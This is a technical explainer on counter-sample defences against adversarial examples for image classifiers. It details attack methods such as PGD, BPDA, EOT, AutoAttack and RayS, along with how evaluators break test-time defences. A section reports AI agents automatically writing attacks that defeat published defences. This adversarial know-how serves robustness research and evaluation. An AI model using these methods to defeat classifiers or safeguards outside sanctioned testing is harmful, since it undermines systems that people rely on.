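# Counter-sample defences against adversarial images, and whether they hold up on ImageNet

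## What a counter-sample is and what holding up on ImageNet requires

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list; the class with the highest score is its prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers have tried two main defences. One is to train a better network, mainly by adversarial training, which uses new adversarial examples generated throughout training. The other is to leave the trained network, called the base classifier, unchanged and do extra computation on every incoming image. A counter-sample is an image that the defender computes from the incoming image, either to classify in its place or to check the incoming image for tampering.

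Adding counter-samples to a classifier does not require retraining it, which saves substantial computation on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. Much of the published evidence on whether counter-samples make a classifier harder to fool comes from far smaller images.

### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

Write x for the image, y for its correct class, δ for the attacker's change and f for the classifier's prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, count an attack as successful if it finds a δ such that

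f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

and x + δ is still a legal image. (They also allow other ways of measuring the size of δ; this is the commonest.) The number ε is the perturbation budget. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers write ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value in the picture up or down by at most eight levels.

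Much smaller budgets can be enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.007 to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave an ImageNet photograph. That ε corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They explain the effect using a single unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

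Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack. The version that most later work uses takes many small steps and goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

Here L is the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back within it.

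For example, suppose ε is 8 levels, α is 2 levels, and a pixel value was 120 in the original photograph, so it may range from 112 to 128. Earlier steps have raised it to 127, and the gradient at that pixel is now +0.003. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so it adds 2 and gives 129. This is above the limit, so the projection sets the value to 128. If the gradient had been negative, the value would have gone to 125. The attack does this to every value in the picture at once, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

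PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is mainly why they think other attacks using only gradients will not do much better. But they ran these restarts on small images and on networks that do no extra computation at test time, so the finding may not hold for a network behind a counter-sample defence.

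### What the defender computes

The term comes from Bokobza and Mirsky (2024), in *Counter-Samples*. Their defence begins with the incoming image plus a little random noise and then takes steps of the form

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ − α · ∇L(cₜ, ŷ),

where ŷ is the class that the base classifier currently predicts. This is close to the attacker's own formula, with a minus where the attacker has a plus, and with ŷ in place of y because the defender does not know the correct class. The result looks more like its predicted class than the original did. The defender also has no budget to respect and may even use pixel values that no real image could have.

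If the incoming image already fools the classifier, ŷ is wrong, and these steps make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. Other researchers have therefore used counter-samples differently, and there are now four main uses. A reinforcing counter-sample strengthens the current prediction, mainly to give misleading answers to an attacker who is probing the system. A revising counter-sample pushes the image away from its current prediction, in the hope that wrong predictions change more easily than right ones. Purification regenerates the image, often with a generative model, to remove the attacker's change. Detection creates a counter-sample by attacking the incoming image, and flags the image as tampered with if the classifier's output changes in an unusual way.

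### What the attacker may know

A claim that a defence works means little until we know which kinds of attack it covers. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, knows the defence, and can compute gradients directly. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs. Score-based query attacks use the class scores, while decision-based ones use only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different model, needing no access to the target while building it, and relies on the tendency of such examples to fool several networks.

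Attackers with less access to the model mostly need more time. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) estimate that white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, whereas query attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. A white-box attacker can also do anything the others can. So if a query attack beats a gradient attack on the same defence, most likely either someone ran the gradient attack badly or the defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

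Carlini and colleagues insist that even an attacker without the weights should know how the defence works. They take this from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only a small, replaceable key is secret. By this standard, the defender can keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each image, but not the existence of the defence. They therefore demand an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence being tested. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them to other defences. If a defence claims only to stop query attacks, breaking it by using the weights is useful to know but does not refute the claim.

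### The measures, and how to convert one into another

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Croce and colleagues point out that a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may always be found.

Bokobza and Mirsky report the attack failure rate instead: among images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the share whose label the attack did not change. It always looks better than robust accuracy, because it leaves out the images that the classifier got wrong to begin with. The conversion is exact for any single attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write it with the success rate, which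 is one minus the failure rate; turned round, it is

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × attack failure rate.

Bokobza and Mirsky tried ten query attacks on a defended ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05 (12.75/255). Clean accuracy with the defence on was 74.3%. The most effective attack was Square, a score-based attack, with a failure rate of 0.519. Robust accuracy was therefore at most 0.743 × 0.519 = 0.386, or 38.6%.

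The 38.6% figure is an upper limit because an attacker can try several attacks, and another attack may fool the classifier on some of the images that the Square attack missed. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the worst result on each image separately. That figure can't be calculated from the published rates. The Square attack, which succeeded every time without the defence, changed 48% of the labels with it, and two others, Bandit and NES, changed 41% and 34%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so the three attacks together could in principle have fooled the classifier on every image. But Carlini and colleagues find that the single worst attack is often close to the image-by-image figure, so the true number for these ten attacks is probably not far below 38.6%.

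The journal version, *Counter-Samples* (2025), leads with an average failure rate of 74.7% for ten attacks on ImageNet. Multiplying that by the clean accuracy would give about 55% accuracy under attack. Averages make the defence look stronger than the worst case does, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack.

Detectors also need a false positive rate, which is the share of untouched images that the detector wrongly flags. A detector that flags everything catches every adversarial example, so a detection rate is nearly useless without a false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues ask for the full curve of one rate against the other as the detection threshold varies. False positives also lower accuracy on clean images. If a classifier is right on 75% of clean images, and a detector in front of it rejects 5% of both the correctly and the incorrectly classified images, the system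 answers correctly on about 71%.

### Why CIFAR-10 results may not carry over

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny colour pictures of things like ships, frogs and trucks. Working with it takes little computing power, and *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that defence papers commonly test only on CIFAR-10 and other small sets. ImageNet here means the commonly used 1,000-class subset. Its photographs vary in size, and researchers usually resize or crop them to 224 × 224 pixels. The image counts below are from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

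| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Usual size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Numbers per image (three colours) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Validation images | 10,000 | 50,000 |

An ImageNet picture thus gives the attacker 49 times as many numbers to adjust, but a reasonable first guess for an ordinary network is that the attack's effect is 7 times as large. The εmn argument would give a factor of 49 if the weights stayed the same size. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that networks with more inputs start out with smaller weights, of typical size 1/√n, so the sum over n inputs grows as n/√n = √n, which is a factor of 7 for these two datasets. They prove this square-root law for many common architectures before training.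 In their experiments it persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, and faded as they penalised large gradients more strongly. The factor of 7 is an estimate from this law, not a measurement on ImageNet.

Experiments that vary only the resolution mostly find that larger pictures are easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, each at four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across, and looked for the smallest average distortion per pixel that let an attack succeed 90% of the time. That distortion shrank as the pictures got larger, for adversarially trained networks as well as ordinary ones. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) found the same trend on two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches.

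Robustness sometimes improves with image size. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), it generally fell as images grew, but under most of the attacks it also fell when images became very small. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) is more relevant here because it tested two defences that clean the input, JPEG compression and a smoothing method, on ImageNet pictures 56, 112 and 224 pixels across. When the attack budget ε was small, the larger pictures did better, though their accuracy fell more steeply as ε rose. A defence that alters the image will therefore not necessarily fail on larger pictures, but its CIFAR-10 result is a poor predictor of its performance on ImageNet.

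The number of classes also matters, probably more for counter-samples than for most defences. A revising counter-sample has to lead the classifier from a wrong class to the right one, and ImageNet has 999 other classes to choose from, compared with nine in CIFAR-10. More than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so purification has to remove the attacker's change without removing the detail that separates one terrier from another. ŷ is also wrong more often on ImageNet, even without an attack. In Bokobza and Mirsky's tests, the undefended networks were right on 92.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 75% of clean ImageNet images.

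ImageNet tests also take a lot of computation, so they often use few images. For each image, the attacker must run the defence at every step, and several times per step if the defence is random. Croce and colleagues attacked one defence on CIFAR-10, whose images contain only 3,072 numbers each, using 10 steps and averaging 200 random runs at each step. A single run took as long as 176 ordinary classifications, so attacking one image took as much work as roughly 350,000 classifications. They used 1,000 images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-tested a batch of published defences, used the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 1,000 random ImageNet images, and samples of 500 or 1,000 have stayed common. When robust accuracy is near 40%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 images and over four with 500. Testing two systems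 on the same images reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them, but a reported gain of one or two points still deserves suspicion.

### The test

To hold up on ImageNet, a counter-sample defence must give the defended system higher robust accuracy than the base classifier alone, on natural images of ImageNet's size and under an attack designed for the defence. The loss of clean accuracy and the added computation must also be acceptable. The attacker gets whatever access the defence is meant to withstand, so a defence may hold up against query attacks but fail against white-box ones.

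The comparison with the base classifier is needed because many of these defences are added to an adversarially trained network that is already hard to fool, and it is easy to credit the defence with the network's own robustness. When Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that compute at test time, all on CIFAR-10, four of them left the system weaker than the base classifier alone. Unlike a failure, a pass is also provisional, since the next attack may be better.

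There is no agreed limit on how much slowdown or loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. In Croce and colleagues' nine cases, the defended system took between 2 and 518 times as long per image as the base classifier. Bokobza and Mirsky's counter-sample defence lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.7 points. It could lose much more and still beat the adversarially trained network they compared it with, which classified only 47.7% of clean images correctly, against 75% for the ordinary network. Someone labelling an archive overnight could accept a fortyfold slowdown to avoid a loss that large, but someone filtering live video could not.

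## How defences that compute at test time are attacked

A counter-sample defence runs an optimisation inside the classifier. The base classifier f labels a counter-sample g(x), often produced by dozens of gradient steps, instead of the image x. When PGD fails against this combined system, either few adversarial examples remain within the perturbation budget, or they are all still there and g has spoilt the gradient that PGD follows. Researchers re-testing published defences have often found a spoilt gradient, and they now have standard tools for repairing the gradient or attacking without it.

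### How an optimisation loop hides the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. They describe three kinds. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because an operation in the defence has no derivative. A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the defence is random. A vanishing or exploding gradient comes from a long chain of computations, each of which shrinks or enlarges the gradient.

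A single counter-sample defence can cause all three gradient problems. Many of these defences move each pixel value by the sign of a gradient. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative is zero there and no gradient passes back through it. Many also start from random noise. A loop of T steps behaves like a very deep network, and by the chain rule its gradient contains a product of T factors, one for each step. Over 40 steps, halving the gradient at each step shrinks it by a factor of about a trillion, while multiplying it by 1.5 at each step enlarges it by a factor of about eleven million.

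Extreme confidence can also stop an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy:

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

Here the z's are the class scores, p_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and the pᵢ are the probabilities it assigns to the others. When p_y is close to 1, every term is close to zero. With two classes and the correct one ahead by 2 points, p_y is 0.88 and the first factor is −0.12. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every label the same but increases the lead to 200 points. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the whole gradient to zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still work with a tiny gradient, but it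 cannot change the image when the gradient is exactly zero.

Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value and divided its scores by constants of up to 1,000. This did not change the model's predictions, but it made PGD work. A counter-sample that strengthens the current prediction pushes the scores towards extreme confidence, so it can make PGD fail and the model look more robust than it is.

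Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a larger budget does not help the attacker, or random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. An attack with no limit on its budget is broken if it doesn't succeed every time, since the attacker could swap in a different photograph. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Two of the seven were presented as robust on ImageNet, and both fell to 0% accuracy.

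### Repairing the gradient with BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues developed for shattered gradients. Neural-network software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs from the image to the loss, and the backward pass runs from the loss back to the pixel values. BPDA keeps the real defence on the forward pass and puts a smooth substitute for g on the backward pass. A counter-sample usually looks much like the incoming image, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. One step of the attack then goes as follows:

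1. Run the defence on the current attacked image x and obtain g(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the base classifier's loss at g(x), as if g(x) were an ordinary input.
3. Move x, not g(x), along that gradient, and bring it back within the budget.

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. A value of 121 becomes 128, as does 122, so the true derivative is zero. BPDA instead computes the gradient at 128 and, if the gradient is positive, raises the original 121 by one step of 2 levels to 123. After a few more such changes across the image, some values cross a rounding boundary and the classifier receives a different image.

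The substitute's gradients are only approximate, so the attack needs more steps than usual. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well saves computation but works far worse, or not at all, because the attacker is then optimising against a system that differs from the real one.

The approximation works less well over long loops, and Croce and colleagues found two ways around this when they re-tested nine test-time defences. Against one defence that takes 20 steps per image, they computed the attack on a 5-step version, then tested the result on the full defence. Against another, they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images in the loop, instead of using only the last, to push the loop's whole path towards a wrong label.

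Athalye and colleagues propose a different method for loops, called reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. The attacker writes x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The defended system then gives f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker no longer has to deal with the loop. For instance, if g replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, h can be that model. The attacker still has to find such an image within the budget.

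BPDA can also be the wrong choice. If every operation in the defence has a usable derivative, differentiating through the defence directly gives a better gradient than any substitute. The original evaluation of one purification defence used BPDA with the identity function and reported 69.7% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues differentiated through the defence, averaged over its randomness, and measured 33.7%.

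### Averaging out randomness with EOT

A random defence gives a different gradient each time it runs. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, is the standard answer: the attacker runs the defence n times on the same image, with fresh random numbers r₁, …, rₙ, and follows the average,

∇E[L(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(x; rᵢ).

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

Suppose the average gradient for some pixel value is +1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 200 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.7 and gives the right sign about 92% of the time, but every attack step then requires 200 runs of an already slow defence, as in the CIFAR-10 attack described earlier. The right number of runs depends on how noisy the defence is. Croce and colleagues used 4 and 16 per step against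 two other random defences. Reported results from an EOT attack with very few runs may therefore reflect mostly noise.

The evaluator can use less compute by fixing the random numbers and attacking the resulting deterministic system. This also shows how much of the apparent robustness came from randomness alone.

### Attacking the base classifier instead

An attacker who has the weights can compute adversarial examples on the base classifier alone and submit them to the defended system. This is a transfer attack whose surrogate model is an exact copy of the target's base classifier. It avoids any obfuscated gradients in the defence and takes no more computation than attacking an ordinary network. The attack succeeds if the counter-samples don't correct the base classifier's mistakes.

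Many defence papers have run this test with AutoAttack, the tool that Croce and Hein built so that evaluators would not have to tune anything. It contains four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it has stopped making progress, and goes back to the best image so far.
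- APGD with a loss called DLR, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is −(z_y − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score). Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so overconfidence of the kind described above cannot flatten it. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes.
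- Square, a score-based query attack that alters random squares of the image, with 5,000 queries.

Nine target classes cover every possible mistake on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they leave out 990 of the 999 wrong classes, presumably the ones least likely to matter.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and it should still be treated as one because stronger attacks exist. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) reports a higher success rate than AutoAttack's on 13 of 15 robust ImageNet models,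 with about a thirtieth of the forward passes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, cites another attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

AutoAttack also assumes a fixed network. RobustBench excludes randomised models and models that run an optimisation on each image, which rules out most counter-sample defences. Researchers proposing these defences have therefore had to adapt AutoAttack themselves, and several made the same mistake.

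AutoAttack returns the original image if it fails to fool the model or if the model was wrong from the start. This is harmless when the evaluator tests the same model, but it is a mistake to use the returned images in a transfer test, because many of them are clean. Croce and colleagues show this on a defence whose base classifier has a robust accuracy of 53.9%. Of every 1,000 images sent through AutoAttack, at least 539 come back clean, and the defended system gets most of them right. The defence then has to classify only a few of the remaining images correctly to look like an improvement.

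AutoAttack also stops increasing the loss once the label has changed. The resulting images can lie just past the boundary between two classes, where a small change by the defence restores the correct label. When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's output, the defended system scored 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points over its base. They then used APGD to maximise the loss on every image and transferred all the results, including those that had failed to change the label. The score fell to 52.2%, slightly below the base.

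Images from failed attacks are worth sending to the defence because they are usually close to a decision boundary, and a defence that changes them may push them across it. The same correction lowered the scores of two other defences by about three points each. Both still showed an apparent gain, which disappeared only when Croce and colleagues attacked the full system with BPDA and EOT. A transfer test from the base classifier is therefore a good way to expose a bad defence, but passing it is only weak evidence that a defence works.

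### Using only the label: RayS

Decision-based attacks need no gradients or scores, so a defence cannot mislead them by altering either. RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020), short for ray searching, is the most important one here. Earlier decision-based attacks estimated a gradient from many labels, whereas RayS searches directly.

Chen and Gu start from the observation that PGD's solutions mostly lie at the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel value has moved by the full amount, up or down. They therefore consider only directions made of +1s and −1s. For each direction, the attack asks how far the image must move before the label changes, and it looks for the direction in which that distance is shortest. It begins with all +1s and then repeats three operations:

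1. Flip the signs in one block of the image.
2. Query the model once, at the shortest successful distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the new direction is no better, so undo the flip and go to the next block.
3. If the label is wrong, find the new, shorter distance by repeated halving, and keep the flip.

If the best distance so far is 10 levels, the attack flips a block and submits the image moved by 10 levels. If the label is correct, the attack has used one query on that block. If the label is wrong, it tries 5 levels, then 7.5 or 2.5, and so on. The attack succeeds once the distance is no greater than ε. It starts with blocks that cover large parts of the image and halves them at each stage. This matters on ImageNet, where flipping an image's 150,528 numbers one at a time would take at least that many queries per pass.

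Against several defences with leading reported scores, RayS lowered robust accuracy by up to 28 points more than PGD did. Chen and Gu recommend it as a check for models that are "falsely robust". Croce and colleagues used it with 10,000 queries per image to show that one prediction-reinforcing defence had added nothing to its base classifier. RayS is less suited to defences that return random labels, because one misleading label can send its search in the wrong direction.

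### Nine defences re-tested

Croce and colleagues combined these tools in 2022 to test nine recent defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each image. Seven compute a counter-sample, and the other two adjust values inside the network. The main tests all used CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 for eight defences and 2/255 for the ninth, and the attacker had full white-box access.

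Every defence scored between 5 and 52 points lower than originally reported. Five of the nine had been added to a base classifier that was already robust, and none of the five improved on it. One tied, at 66.6%, and four scored lower. Two of those four losses were under two points, so it is safer to call the defences "no better" than "worse". The other four defences raised the robustness of their base classifiers from between 0% and 7.7% to between 3.7% and 33.7%, but ordinary adversarial training does better without the slowdown, which was as much as 518-fold in this study.

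No single attack was best throughout. Against the nine defences, the strongest results came from seven different combinations of APGD, BPDA, EOT, transfer and RayS. Croce and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist, which extends the general guidelines that Carlini, Athalye and others had published in 2019:

1. Transfer attacks from the base classifier, and preferably from other models too. Send the unsuccessful perturbed images as well, never the clean originals.
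2. Check with query attacks, such as Square and RayS, that the defended system is more robust than its base.
3. Attack the full defence with strong gradient attacks wherever possible, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradient is missing or has vanished, use BPDA and try several substitutes, including the gradients at intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random numbers at each attack step.
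6. Design an attack for this particular defence. It should beat the general-purpose ones, and if it doesn't, the attack probably needs more work.

Two of the nine original papers had failed the last point because their own adaptive attacks were weaker than the non-adaptive ones. The study leaves open what would happen on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues suggest that a slow defence might still be worthwhile if it slowed the attacker down even more.

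### What thirteen broken defences had in common

A checklist helps only if the evaluator uses it well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although nearly all the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. Some of those attacks had beaten an earlier defence and were reused without checking whether they suited the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might be weak, built a loss to exploit the weakness, and revised the loss when the attack failed.

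Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. They recommend attacking the whole defence if it has usable derivatives, and otherwise targeting the one or two components it relies on. An attacker can also change the goal, for example by picking a natural photograph of another class and altering the image until the network's internal values match that photograph's. This tends to get past a detector as well as the classifier.

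Much of the advice from Tramèr and colleagues concerns the loss, which must be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. An attacker who has to fool a classifier and avoid a detector might add up a score for each. That total can rise because the image is getting better at avoiding the detector, even though the classifier still labels it correctly. Running the attack for longer does not fix this. Once the loss is consistent, the attacker should try several ways of maximising it, including query attacks when the gradient is poor. A defence combined with adversarial training also needs a strong attack during that training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

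Six years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) described the field as a persistent cycle of defences being proposed and then broken.

### Automating the attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks, within a year of Tramèr and colleagues concluding that such attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, they treated attacks as combinations of reusable parts: an attack algorithm with its settings, a loss, and changes to the network such as removing a layer or inserting BPDA. Their program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then builds a sequence of attacks, choosing each one for the images that the earlier ones failed on. Tested on 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial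 examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. Yao and colleagues still thought that inventing a truly new attack could not be automated.

AI agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, as a human evaluator would. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published image defences, plus 24 that a course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its level on clean images. It runs the defence, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and then extends that to many steps. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defences, breaking 11 of the 51. The July version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates on these defences of 30% for Claude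 Opus 4 alone and 37% for several agents together, with 87% on the course versions.

In the March results, 20 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came before it had a usable version of the defence running, often because the code was awkward. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Sonnet failed at making the defence differentiable in another nine cases. Most of the remaining failures involved gradients that existed but did not point in a useful direction, and Sonnet never correctly repaired an obfuscated gradient.

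These scores are over a year old and half the failures were largely programming problems, so current models would very likely do much better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers. The claim "cannot be automated" is no longer literally true, because agents have broken published defences, each with different code, by writing the attacks themselves.

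The benchmark counts a defence as broken only if an attack at least halves its accuracy, which is too lenient for counter-samples. A defended system with 61% robust accuracy would count as unbroken even if its base classifier alone had 63%. An agent testing such a defence would also have to attack the base classifier and compare the two results.

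## Counter-samples that reinforce the classifier's prediction

The simplest kind of counter-sample makes the base classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, do this with what they call an anti-adversary layer, which edits each image before it reaches the trained network. They reason that an attack works by lowering the network's confidence in the correct class, so the defender should raise it again. Bokobza and Mirsky use nearly the same procedure but add random noise first.

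### The two algorithms

The anti-adversary layer processes an incoming image x as follows:

1. Classify x with the base classifier and keep the predicted label ŷ.
2. Start with a change γ of zero.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for ŷ at x + γ, and move every pixel value one step of size α against the gradient's sign: γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(x + γ, ŷ)).
4. Do step 3 K times in all, then return the base classifier's scores for x + γ.

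The usual settings are K = 2 steps and a step size of α = 0.15, which is about 38 of the 255 pixel levels. Two steps can therefore move a pixel value by about 77 levels, nearly ten times the common attack budget of 8. Alfarra and colleagues used α = 0.01 for networks without adversarial training, including the one they tested on ImageNet.

Bokobza and Mirsky's algorithm adds Gaussian noise z to the incoming image, takes k of the gradient steps described earlier, c ← c − α · ∇L(c, ŷ), and classifies the result. The two algorithms compare as follows:

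| | Anti-adversary layer | Counter-samples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | x | x plus Gaussian noise |
| Predicted label | Computed once | Computed again at every step |
| Step | Sign of the gradient | Raw gradient |
| Number of steps | 2 | 10 |
| Step size α | 0.15 or 0.01 | 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on ImageNet |
| Passes through the network | 3 forward, 2 backward | 11 forward, 10 backward |

The step sizes aren't comparable, because a signed step moves every pixel value by α whatever the size of the gradient, while a raw step is proportional to the gradient. The gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, which may be why Bokobza and Mirsky found little difference between 1 and 50 steps. Recomputing the label matters only if a step overshoots and changes it. In that case, the anti-adversary layer would move the image back towards its original label, whereas the counter-sample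 algorithm would continue towards the new one.

### A worked example with two pixels

Take an image with two pixel values between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier with the score

s = 3x₁ − x₂.

The classifier predicts A if s is positive and B if s is negative, and its probability for A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The image (0.3, 0.5) belongs to class A and has a score of 0.4. The anti-adversary layer raises the score by increasing the first value and decreasing the second. With α = 0.15, each step adds 3 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6 to the score. After two steps the image is (0.6, 0.2) and the score is 1.6.

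Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.125 changes the image to (0.175, 0.625). Its score is −0.1, so the base classifier predicts B. The layer then reinforces B by moving the values the other way, to (−0.125, 0.925), which has a score of −1.3. The first value is no longer a legal pixel value, but the algorithm allows this.

| | Original image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the layer | 0.4 | −0.1 |
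| Score with the layer | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Probability of A without the layer | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Probability of A with the layer | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Label, with or without the layer | A | B |

The attack succeeds in both cases, and with the layer the classifier is more confident in its mistake.

The layer changes the scores that an attacker gets back, but it does not move the decision boundary. The probability curve becomes flatter on each side of the boundary. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A. For the original image, the slope falls from 0.24 to 0.14, so the same small change to the image has a little over half its former effect on the probability. At the boundary, s = 0, the probability jumps from 0.77 just on the A side to 0.23 just on the B side.

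Raw gradient steps have the same effect but get smaller as the score rises. Without noise and with α = 0.1, the first three steps raise the score from 0.4 to 0.80, 1.11 and 1.36, and after ten steps it reaches about 2.3. If an image already scores 7, the first raw step adds only 0.001, whereas a signed step would still add 0.6.

### Why the defended system inherits the base classifier's mistakes

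If the layer never changes a label, the defended system g gives every image the same label as the base classifier f. If an attacker finds a change δ within the budget for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, then g(x + δ) = f(x + δ) ≠ y, so the same image fools the defended system. The converse also holds, so f and g have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. Any measured difference in robust accuracy must come from attacks that missed existing adversarial examples.

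Croce and colleagues used this argument to conclude that the anti-adversary layer gives no fundamental gain in robustness. Alfarra and colleagues had already accepted most of the argument, noting in their own paper that whatever fools the base classifier also fools the layer. They present this as a lower bound, meaning that adding the layer can't make a network less robust. But the same reasoning also gives an upper bound, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to use the layer.

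The weak point is the claim by Alfarra and colleagues that correctly classified images stay correct by construction. This is true of the linear example, but it isn't guaranteed for a network with many classes. Lowering the loss for ŷ raises its probability, perhaps from 0.30 to 0.35, but another class could rise from 0.25 to 0.40 at the same time. ŷ is certain to remain the top prediction only if its probability is above one half. A large step can also overshoot and raise the loss.

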